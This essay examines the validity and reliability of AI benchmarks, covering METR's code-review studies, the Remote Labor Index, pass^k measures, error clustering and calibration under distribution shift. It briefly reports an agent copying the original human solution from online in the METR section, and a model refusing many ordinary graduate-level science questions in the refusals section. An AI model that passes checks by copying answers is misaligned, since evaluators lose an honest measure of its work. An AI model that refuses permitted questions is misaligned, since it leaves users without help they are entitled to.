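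Convergent validity means that different tests of the same thing agree. In September 2026, two indexes that each combine many benchmarks disagreed about which model was best. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). But Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, five points below Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Both organizations scored Fable 5.1 three points higher than Astra on coding. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that the two organizations agree more on what counts as coding ability than on what counts as general ability.

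A test has discriminant validity if its scores don't depend on things it shouldn't measure. GSM8K tests mathematical reasoning with grade-school word problems, but its makers acknowledge that reading comprehension adds to the difficulty, so a model could do badly because it misreads the questions. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such side skills separately. They found that 21% of benchmarks require a specific output format, which can itself be hard for a model.

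Freiesleben wants researchers to write down, before they build a test, which tasks make up an ability and which other abilities should or shouldn't accompany it. Test scores can then contradict this theory. When they do, either the theory or the test may be wrong, and he would usually suspect the test first because benchmark design is still immature. Using a test already proven on people does not avoid the problem, because a model may have read the questions in training, and the test may then measure its memory instead of its reasoning.

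### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences that each introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark. The results, published in November 2025, suggest that benchmark makers often leave the four assumptions untested.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a request in plain English. About 12% took all their items from whatever data was easy to get. Exact matching against a reference answer was by far the most common scoring method, and 81% used it for at least some items. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so many published rankings may reflect chance.

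Just over half of the papers (53%) offered evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers counted even those that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the comparison the bookkeeper would need.

These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, the average agreement was 0.52 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. The review covers only papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without a conference paper.

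Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics but were less satisfied with its use as a test of general logical reasoning. They also think contamination has probably raised its scores, because models do significantly worse on a new set of similar questions. A popular benchmark can lose validity even if every developer acts in good faith. Researchers keep the methods that improve the score and drop the others, so over time the methods fit the test better than they fit the ability it is meant to measure.

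### Attempts to measure validity

Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together partly because larger models do better at nearly everything, so the correlation alone doesn't establish convergent validity, meaning that the benchmarks measure the same ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of model size. A standard statistical method for finding the abilities behind test scores attributed 72% of the shared variation to a single factor, which partly tracked model size.

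Kearns then built a model that treats size and ability separately and used it to predict scores on a task left out of the ability estimates. Its average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the leading alternative and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. Its improvement over the alternative was not statistically significant ($p = 0.64$), and one of the 19 tasks accounts for about 70% of it. The warning about size is therefore better supported than the new method. Both methods also predict scores on one benchmark task from scores on others, not performance on real work.

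Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging leaderboards by predictive validity. They measure it with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of $n$ systems on the test with their order on new cases. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses.

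Their main evidence comes from a contest in which 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance. The organizers compared the public leaderboard with a hidden test. For planning, the correlation between the two was 0.69 among 20 teams, and average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden test. For carrying out the plans, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.64 to 0.45.

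Patel and colleagues conclude that aggregate scores do not predict what users would see in deployment. This goes too far, because the hidden test was itself a test rather than deployment, and the planning ranks carried over to it fairly well. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores, and it is hard to rank systems that close even with a good test. The second result makes a very high correlation unlikely, but 13 teams are too few to show much more.

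### METR's studies of AI-written code

Software offers better evidence, because automatic tests and experienced developers can both judge the same work. In *SWE-bench Verified*, a widely used benchmark, a model gets a description of a real problem from an open-source project and writes a change to the code. The change passes if the project's tests succeed.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, first examined the difference in its August 2025 *Research Update*. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found none usable as written. The four that had passed the tests would have needed about 26 minutes of repairs on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. In several other runs, the agent found the original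 human solution online. METR excluded these runs, but an automatic grader would have counted a copied solution as a success.

In a larger study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the changes, 265 had passed the tests, and METR used the other 31 to check whether the tests reject good work. Nobody told the maintainers who or what had written each change.

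Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 100% would mean doing as well as the human-written changes. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the scores from the automatic tests.

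Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The two gaps together imply these averages:

| Outcome | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The change passed the tests | 58% |
| Maintainers would accept it | 23% |
| The same, adjusted for the human baseline | 33% |

METR says roughly half of the test-passing changes were unacceptable even after the adjustment, but the share is slightly above 40% based on the averages in the table.

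METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline, 68%, is based on 47 changes, so it has a margin of about 13 points either way. A baseline of 55% would give a gap of 16 points and a baseline of 81% would give a gap of 30, so the existence of the gap is more certain than its size.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests: some did not solve the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. In the first two cases, the tests missed a functional error. In the third, the code worked but fell short of maintainers' standards that the tests did not check. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude Opus 4 passed only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures concerned code quality alone. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality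 than the Anthropic models.

METR also used the results to estimate the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. METR found weaker evidence that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores. That difference was significant only at the 10% level, and it shrank when METR included only the best model at each point in time.

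METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study is from 2025, and current models may do much better. However, METR favored the models by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault it had found in every passing change in 2025.

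### GPT-6 Astra at mathematics and at freelance work

Newer models can still score very differently on different tests. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the test as saturated, meaning it has almost no room left to show improvement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the same model scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work, and that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

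The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects from the freelance platform Upwork, in 23 fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. If the two models attempted all 240 projects, they succeeded on about 50 and 99 of them. Chance could move each score by about 5 or 6 points, which is too little to explain the difference between them.

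The two Astra scores are compatible. A FrontierMath problem calls for one answer that a program can check, while a freelance project may call for a 3D model, several images and a floor plan, and one serious fault can spoil the whole delivery. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how GPT-5.5, an earlier model, handed in an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a grader that checked only the picture would have missed.

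How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They finished some digital art and coding jobs in minutes but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A model's success on problems that defeat most mathematicians is therefore weak evidence that it can do ordinary office work.

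The Remote Labor Index has weaknesses of its own as a measure of work. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and then to 41.3%, but part of the rise may come from improvements to the test setup. The testers gave each model up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent that criticizes the work before delivery. We also don't know what a person would score. If a second, equally skilled freelancer did every project and ties were rare, evaluators would prefer that freelancer's work only about half the time, so a score of 41.3% may be closer to professional level than it looks.

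Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average. The follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Partial credit can make work look nearly finished when an employer would still send it back. But these are the tasks of one research organization, and other employers may find the models more useful.

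Hong and colleagues give three reasons benchmark scores overstate how useful models are. Benchmark makers often set the difficulty based on what earlier models could do rather than what people can do. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models for the test, much as schools prepare students for the SAT.

### When scores are too low

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI found many such cases when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken.

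Three of the four main faults can make a correct solution fail. Some tests require details of the code that the instructions don't mention. Some instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce, and others point the model toward the wrong behavior. The fourth fault is that some tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers named this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

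The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of the 80 points must come from broken tasks. The models may have benefited from loose tests, guessed the missing requirements or remembered the original solutions. The score could therefore be too low on some tasks and too high on others. Nobody can tell from the total which effect is larger, and OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

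Benchmarks differ in how often their tests wrongly reject a change. In METR's check of SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for overly strict tests, this had happened on only 1 of 27 tasks.

A model's score can depend as much on the program that connects it to a test as on the test itself. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that the model Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles, with the organizers' standard program and 99.9% with one adapted to the developer's system. The higher figure is better evidence of what the model can do, but users whose software is closer to the standard program may see performance nearer the lower figure.

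A benchmark score also depends on how testers count refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, which has strict safeguards against misuse, declined many questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. When another Claude model answered the refused questions, the combined accuracy was 93%. When the testers counted refusals as failures, accuracy was 56%. The second number understates how many questions Fable 5 could answer correctly, but it is the right one for a chemist who would get the refusals and has no other model to use.

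A single run of a single model can also understate what a user could achieve with several models and repeated runs. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks. Choosing the best model for each question cut errors by an average of 54% compared with the top model on each benchmark. Also choosing the best answer from the repeated runs raised the reduction to 82%.

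These figures are upper limits. Reaching the first would require the user to know in advance which model will do best on each question, and reaching the second would require a judge that makes no mistakes and costs nothing. The 54% is also an average of percentages, which gives great weight to benchmarks where few errors remained. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, which removed only 36% of the errors. A programmer with good tests can capture some of this gain by generating several solutions and keeping one that passes, but the bookkeeper can't, because she has no perfect judge to pick the right answer when five models give her three different deadlines.

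### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how well a model will do a job. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index that scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators scored it at 6.3%. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A developer could use such a judge to see whether a new version of a model has improved, but not to tell a client how many projects the model will complete.

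Benchmark comparisons between models work best when the models run in the same setup and scores still have room to rise. They are less useful across different kinds of work, as Astra's results in mathematics and freelancing show.

A low score can be informative even when a high one is not. If a model fails simple, well-made questions about contract dates, it will probably also fail on real contracts, which are longer and messier. A bookkeeper can use public scores to rule out weak models before spending time on a trial. The individual errors also show developers what to fix.

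A benchmark score measures real work almost directly when the test items are the work itself. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) introduces a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each statement in a form that a computer can check. A model trained before then cannot have memorized the solutions, and each success is new mathematics.

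The bookkeeper's firm could apply the same idea to 50 of its old contracts whose deadlines it already knows. If the chatbot gets 45 right, its estimated accuracy is 90%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A large public benchmark would give a more precise number, but the firm's old contracts are the kind it works with, and a model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

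## What an average score says about a single answer

Two very different chatbots could both score 90% on the firm's old contracts. Chatbot A makes errors at random, so each answer has a 90% chance of being right, even when the bookkeeper asks about the same contract again. Chatbot B misreads every contract with a handwritten amendment, which make up a tenth of the files, and reads the rest correctly.

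Suppose she has 100 new contracts, and checking each takes half a day. If she knows B's weakness, she can check just the ten amended contracts in five days and end up with 100 correct dates. With one answer per contract from A, she would have to check all 100 to find about ten errors, which would take 50 days.

B is more dangerous until somebody discovers its weakness. Asking A twice exposes most of its errors, because the second answer is usually right when the first is wrong. She would check the roughly 19 contracts where the answers differ, and on average at most one wrong date would get through. When B is wrong, it gives the same wrong date both times. B's accuracy would also fall if a new client's contracts had more amendments, while A's would stay at 90%.

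Errors are hardest to manage when they repeat on every try but follow no pattern a user could recognize. Asking the same question twice doesn't expose them, and a user reviewing contracts can't tell which ones are risky and set them aside.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average can't distinguish between these cases. They add that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works alone.

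### pass@k and pass^k

A tester can tell A from B by asking each question several times. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a system answers question $i$ correctly on one try. For $T$ questions and $k$ independent tries at each, pass@k is the average chance that at least one try is right, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the average chance that all of them are:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^k\bigr] \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^{\,k}$$

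| | One try | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 19% |
| Chatbot B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Programmers use pass@k because they can test several attempts and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where every customer with the same request should get the right result.

Nobody knows $p_i$ exactly, so testers estimate both measures from $n$ tries, of which $c$ were right:

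$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@4 and pass^4 are calculated for each question and then averaged over the questions. A question with five right answers in six tries has a pass@4 of 1 and a pass^4 of 5/15, or one third.

The pass^k score is the share of tasks that a model completes on every one of $k$ tries. If every task were equally hard, pass^k would equal the one-try accuracy raised to the power $k$. A higher value means that the errors cluster on some tasks. In the original τ-bench tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of a simulated retailer's customer requests on one try, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Yao and colleagues reasonably read the drop as a sign of inconsistency. But equally hard tasks would have given a pass^8 of $0.61^8$, or about 2%, so the model must have completed some tasks almost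 every time.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task on two agent benchmarks. They scored consistency as the average of $(2p_i-1)^2$, which gives chatbot A 0.64 and chatbot B 1, since a task that always fails counts as consistent. Even the latest models were only modestly consistent, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Stated confidence had become better calibrated in recent models, but on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, it had not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures. One of the two benchmarks had only 26 usable tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

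### How the prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* were chosen

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied pass^k to tasks that most people find easy. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, word order or layout but keep the logic.

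The Google researchers included an original only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to find it easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of seven models had to get each variant wrong. This produced 315 families. Four people then tried each original without a calculator or web search, and the researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four had solved the original. They removed another 115 after an audit for ambiguous prompts and wrong reference answers.

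On the remaining originals, people were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute. The filter raised their score, since it guaranteed at least 75% accuracy. Even so, 12 of the 18 models the researchers tested had higher one-try accuracy across all the prompts. People didn't solve the variants or repeat any task, so the study doesn't show that they are more consistent than the models.

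### Why the errors are not independent

Each model answered every prompt six times. The strictest measure, family pass^4, estimates the chance that four tries at each of the four prompts in a family are all right, 16 in total. These are the results for the top five models, with the figure that independent errors would give:

| Model | One try | All 4 tries at one prompt | All 16 tries | All 16 if errors were independent |
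|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |

Kelly and colleagues emphasize that scores of 96% to 98% on one try fall to an average of 85.8% when all 16 tries must be right. If errors were independent, the scores would fall much further, to $0.96^{16}$, or 52%, for an accuracy of 96%, and to 72% for an accuracy of 98%. The models do better than that because their errors cluster on particular prompts.

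The published figures also show that when GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got a prompt wrong, the chance that three more tries would all be wrong was above 90%. For the other four models it was roughly 60% to 70%. Asking Astra again would therefore expose few of its errors, which fits the earlier finding that repeated errors don't become rarer as models grow.

The clusters of errors are narrow. If errors on the four prompts of a family were unrelated, Gemini 4 Carbon would get all 16 tries right in about $0.938^4$, or 77%, of families. The actual figure is only slightly higher, at 80.5%. Among the top 12 models, most families with any error had errors on just one prompt. A bookkeeper who catches a mistake on one contract therefore can't assume that the chatbot will either fail or succeed on a very similar one.

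Different models often fail the same prompt. In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That prompt produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three produced 11 in total. A wrong reference answer could cause the same pattern, but when Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the failures, it flagged only about 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct, so shared blind spots more likely explain most of them. When models share blind spots, a second model is less useful for checking the first.

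Misreading images is a broad weakness that is easy to recognize. It caused about 73% of the wrong answers, for example through miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. When Gemini 4 Carbon was allowed to reason longer, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. A user could reasonably check its answers about pictures more often than its answers about text, although most checks of the picture answers would find nothing wrong.

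### What the selection does to the scores

The test includes only prompts that some model had already failed, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% doesn't measure its accuracy on easy questions in general. Suppose only one easy prompt in twenty would pass this filter, and Astra never fails the other nineteen. Its accuracy on easy prompts would then be 99.9%. Its errors would be rarer but at least as clustered, because Astra makes none on the added prompts.

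Sixteen of the 18 models were released after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so nobody chose the prompts to defeat those models in particular. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because newer models may share weaknesses with older ones. The choice of models used to select the prompts may also affect the ranking, since six of the seven came from Google or Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with earlier ones from the same company, the selection favored OpenAI, whose models took three of the top five places.

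Family pass@4, the researchers' measure of capability, is less informative. It requires one right answer in 16 tries over four prompts. Even the lowest-ranked model, which had a one-try accuracy of 68.7%, scored 98.8% on it.

### PredictaBoard

Knowing that errors cluster helps only if someone can identify the risky questions before relying on the answers. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a second model, called an assessor, can do this. The assessor learns from questions that the first model has already answered and that people or programs have graded, then estimates the first model's chance of success on a new question. It isn't allowed to see the new answer, so a persuasive wrong answer can't mislead it, and users can avoid running the first model on questions it will probably get wrong. But this also means the assessor can't use helpful evidence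 such as disagreement among several answers.

The main measure combines the skill of both models. A tester sets a tolerated error rate, say 5%, and accepts only questions for which the assessor's estimate is above some threshold. She then looks for the lowest threshold that keeps errors among the accepted answers within the limit. The score is the share of all questions accepted:

$$S(\varepsilon) = \max_t \{\text{share accepted at threshold } t : \text{error rate among accepted} \le \varepsilon\}$$

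With a tolerance of 5%, this share is zero for chatbot A, because no subset of contracts has an expected error rate below 10%. It is 90% for chatbot B, provided the assessor can recognize an amended contract. With a tolerance of 10%, both chatbots could handle every contract. The measure therefore shows a difference between the chatbots that accuracy doesn't, and a user can use it to decide how much work to hand over.

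Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 12 simple assessors on each of 41 models, including three versions of GPT-4o, using multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Most assessors were close to useless, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. The most accurate model was right 75% of the time. The best pairs of model and assessor did well at an error tolerance of 20%, but the share of accepted questions fell sharply at 10% and was near zero below 5%. The best pair at one tolerance was often not the best at another, so a user should choose a pair based on the error rate she can tolerate.

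These results are a low baseline, and better predictions may be possible. The assessors saw only a numerical summary of the question's text and had no access to the model's internal activations, although the rules allow such access.

### Newer attempts to predict single answers

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a model's activations to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. They recorded the activations after the model had read each question but before it wrote anything, then averaged them separately for questions it went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. A new question's score was the position of its activations along the line between the two averages. On trivia questions, this method was slightly worse than an assessor that read the text, but it carried over better to other factual subjects. About 160 graded questions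 were enough for robust results, so a small firm could use the method if it had access to the model's activations.

A user would also like to know why a question is risky. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, including how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge each question requires. Assessors that used these ratings predicted whether individual answers would be correct better than assessors that used the question text directly, especially on new tasks. The ratings can also describe the kind of question a model tends to get wrong. One small DeepSeek model had an estimated ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical question demands level 2, and 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems that demand level 4 or 5.

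Predicting a system's average score is much easier than predicting its individual answers. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate the accuracy of other AI systems from their names, a few public facts and sample questions. On seven benchmarks older than Claude's training cutoff, the estimates explained 50% to 89% of the differences between systems. But on four of five large benchmarks, Claude's ratings of question difficulty explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions.

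Shan and colleagues built their predictor for a 2026 competition in which entrants forecast a system's answers on an unseen benchmark after seeing at most 31 graded ones. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another entry, which ignores the content of the questions and estimates only the system's success rate. That entry still cut the Brier score by 24.6% compared with a constant guess of 50%. Beating a constant guess of 50% is therefore no evidence that a predictor can tell risky questions from safe ones. To test for that ability, a tester should compare the predictor with a constant forecast equal to the system's average accuracy.

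Other models can help identify hard questions. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared a model's own judgment of whether it would succeed, sampled 20 times, with the average judgment of a group of models asked once each. The group predicted the model's success better in all but one comparison, which was nearly a tie. This suggests that the models mostly recognize difficulty they share, which is consistent with the shared failures in *Humanity's First Exam*. The bookkeeper could ask several chatbots whether a contract looks hard, but they would probably not warn her about handwritten amendments if only her own chatbot misreads them.

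## Failure outside the tested domain

If half of a new client's contracts have handwritten amendments, chatbot B will be right on only 50% of the client's contracts. The drop from 90% comes entirely from the change in the mix of contracts, not from a flaw in the chatbot or its test.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift can come about in several ways. Let $x$ be a question and $y$ its right answer. The probability of meeting a particular pair is

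$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

where $P(x)$ describes how often each question comes up and $P(y \mid x)$ describes which answer is right for it.

With the new client, only $P(x)$ changes. Hard contracts are more common, but each contract has the same deadline it would have had before. Researchers call this covariate shift.

In a concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same question gets a different right answer. If a new law shortens notice periods, a correct answer about a contract may become wrong even though the contract's text hasn't changed. A new grading standard can have a similar effect. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) used images and sentence pairs, each judged by about 50 or 100 people. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, confidence matched the spread of human opinion better when it was adjusted to fit that spread than when it was adjusted to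 fit a single right label. The models were small, with at most 340 million parameters.

A question can also be of a kind the test didn't include. Suppose the firm's old files are all supply contracts, and the new client sends a lease. The score on the old files provides no direct information about leases, and reweighting the old results can't add any.

### Unlike the test or unlike the training data

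"Out-of-distribution" can mean unlike the data a model learned from or unlike the data it was tested on. If an image classifier learned from 50,000 labeled photographs, anyone who has those photographs can check whether a new image is unlike them. A commercial language model is trained on much of the web, and its developer rarely publishes a list of the texts. Even with a list, a contract clause might appear in the texts in another language, in other words or in pieces. It is therefore very hard to show that the clause is new to the model.

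Showing that a clause is outside the test is much easier, because the tester has every test question. If no question involves a lease, the test did not measure accuracy on leases. The model may still be accurate on leases because its training data included thousands of them, but the test score is not evidence of that.

### The same model at 90.5% and 68%

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. It is right on 95% of familiar questions and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If a share $u$ of the questions is unfamiliar, its accuracy is

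$$0.95(1-u) + 0.50u = 0.95 - 0.45u$$

| | Unfamiliar questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the test | 10% | 0.905 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| In use | 60% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

The model looks almost perfectly calibrated in the test only because two errors nearly cancel out. It is underconfident by 0.05 on the many familiar questions and overconfident by 0.40 on the few unfamiliar ones. In use, most questions are unfamiliar, so the model is overconfident on average.

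Lowering every confidence to 0.68 would correct the average, but the model would then be underconfident by 0.27 on familiar questions and overconfident by 0.18 on unfamiliar ones. The average would also be wrong again if the mix changed. Using 0.95 for familiar questions and 0.50 for unfamiliar ones would keep the model calibrated under any mix. With 60% unfamiliar questions, it would also raise AUROC from 0.5 to 0.75. To set these two values, the tester must tell the two kinds of question apart and have enough graded answers to each. A test of 1,000 questions would include only 100 unfamiliar ones, so the estimate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

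A concept shift could produce the same drop. If 10% of the questions are still unfamiliar but a new law cuts accuracy on familiar questions from 95% to 70%, overall accuracy is again 68%. Reweighting the old grades would not help, so the tester would have to regrade the test under the new law.

### Image classifiers in 2019

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of confidence methods on inputs that differ from the training data. The researchers knew what data their classifiers had been trained on, so they could be sure which inputs were unlike it. They distorted photographs from two datasets in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each.

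Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence using a held-out sample, gave a low expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary test images, but the ECE rose sharply under strong distortion. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the size of a single network did not help under medium or strong distortion.

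The researchers also gave classifiers inputs from different datasets, for which none of the available labels was right. For example, they showed pictures of letters to a classifier trained on handwritten digits. With most methods, the classifier was still highly confident, so its confidence was not a reliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Temperature scaling has a similar weakness in language models. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that a preference-trained model was overconfident on out-of-distribution questions, and that temperature scaling only partly corrected this.

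### Accuracy on altered and harder questions

In earlier language models, small changes to a prompt could sharply lower accuracy. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B on prompts altered without changing the task. Adding typos to questions about whether a price lay within a range cut accuracy from 96% to 80%. Rephrasing sentences the model had to complete, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", cut it from 98% to 71%. The researchers chose alterations that lowered accuracy, so these drops are larger than a typical change would cause.

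The best current models seem to have nearly closed this gap on easy questions, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on *Humanity's First Exam*, which consists mostly of altered prompts.

Moving to a harder specialty still causes large drops. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, compared standard medical exam questions with specialist ones. They asked five recent models 200 questions of each kind and had them state their confidence:

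| Model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, specialist | AUROC, standard | AUROC, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 57.5% | 0.869 | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 45.0% | 0.842 | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 41.0% | 0.542 | 0.408 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 31.0% | 0.815 | 0.532 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 30.5% | 0.461 | 0.493 |

Accuracy was 37 to 60 percentage points lower on the specialist questions than on the standard ones. Part of the drop comes from the format, since the specialist questions have ten options instead of four. Newer models did better than Qwen2.5-32B, an older model in the same study, which answered only 14.8% of the specialist questions correctly. The study did not include the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may do better.

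Confidence clearly failed in the same way for only three of the five models, although the researchers say it did for all five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 already had AUROCs near 0.5 on the standard questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also made only eight errors on those questions, too few for a precise AUROC.

Qwen2.5-32B's AUROC fell from 0.781 to 0.506, but much of that drop was unavoidable. The model answered 14.8% of the ten-option questions correctly, and random guessing would get 10%. If it knew a share $k$ of the answers and guessed the rest, then $k + 0.1(1-k) = 0.148$, so $k$ is about 5%. Nearly two thirds of its right answers would then be lucky guesses, which no confidence method can tell from unlucky ones. Even a perfect signal of what the model knew would have had an AUROC of only about 0.68. This explanation works less well for the newer models, which scored far above chance.

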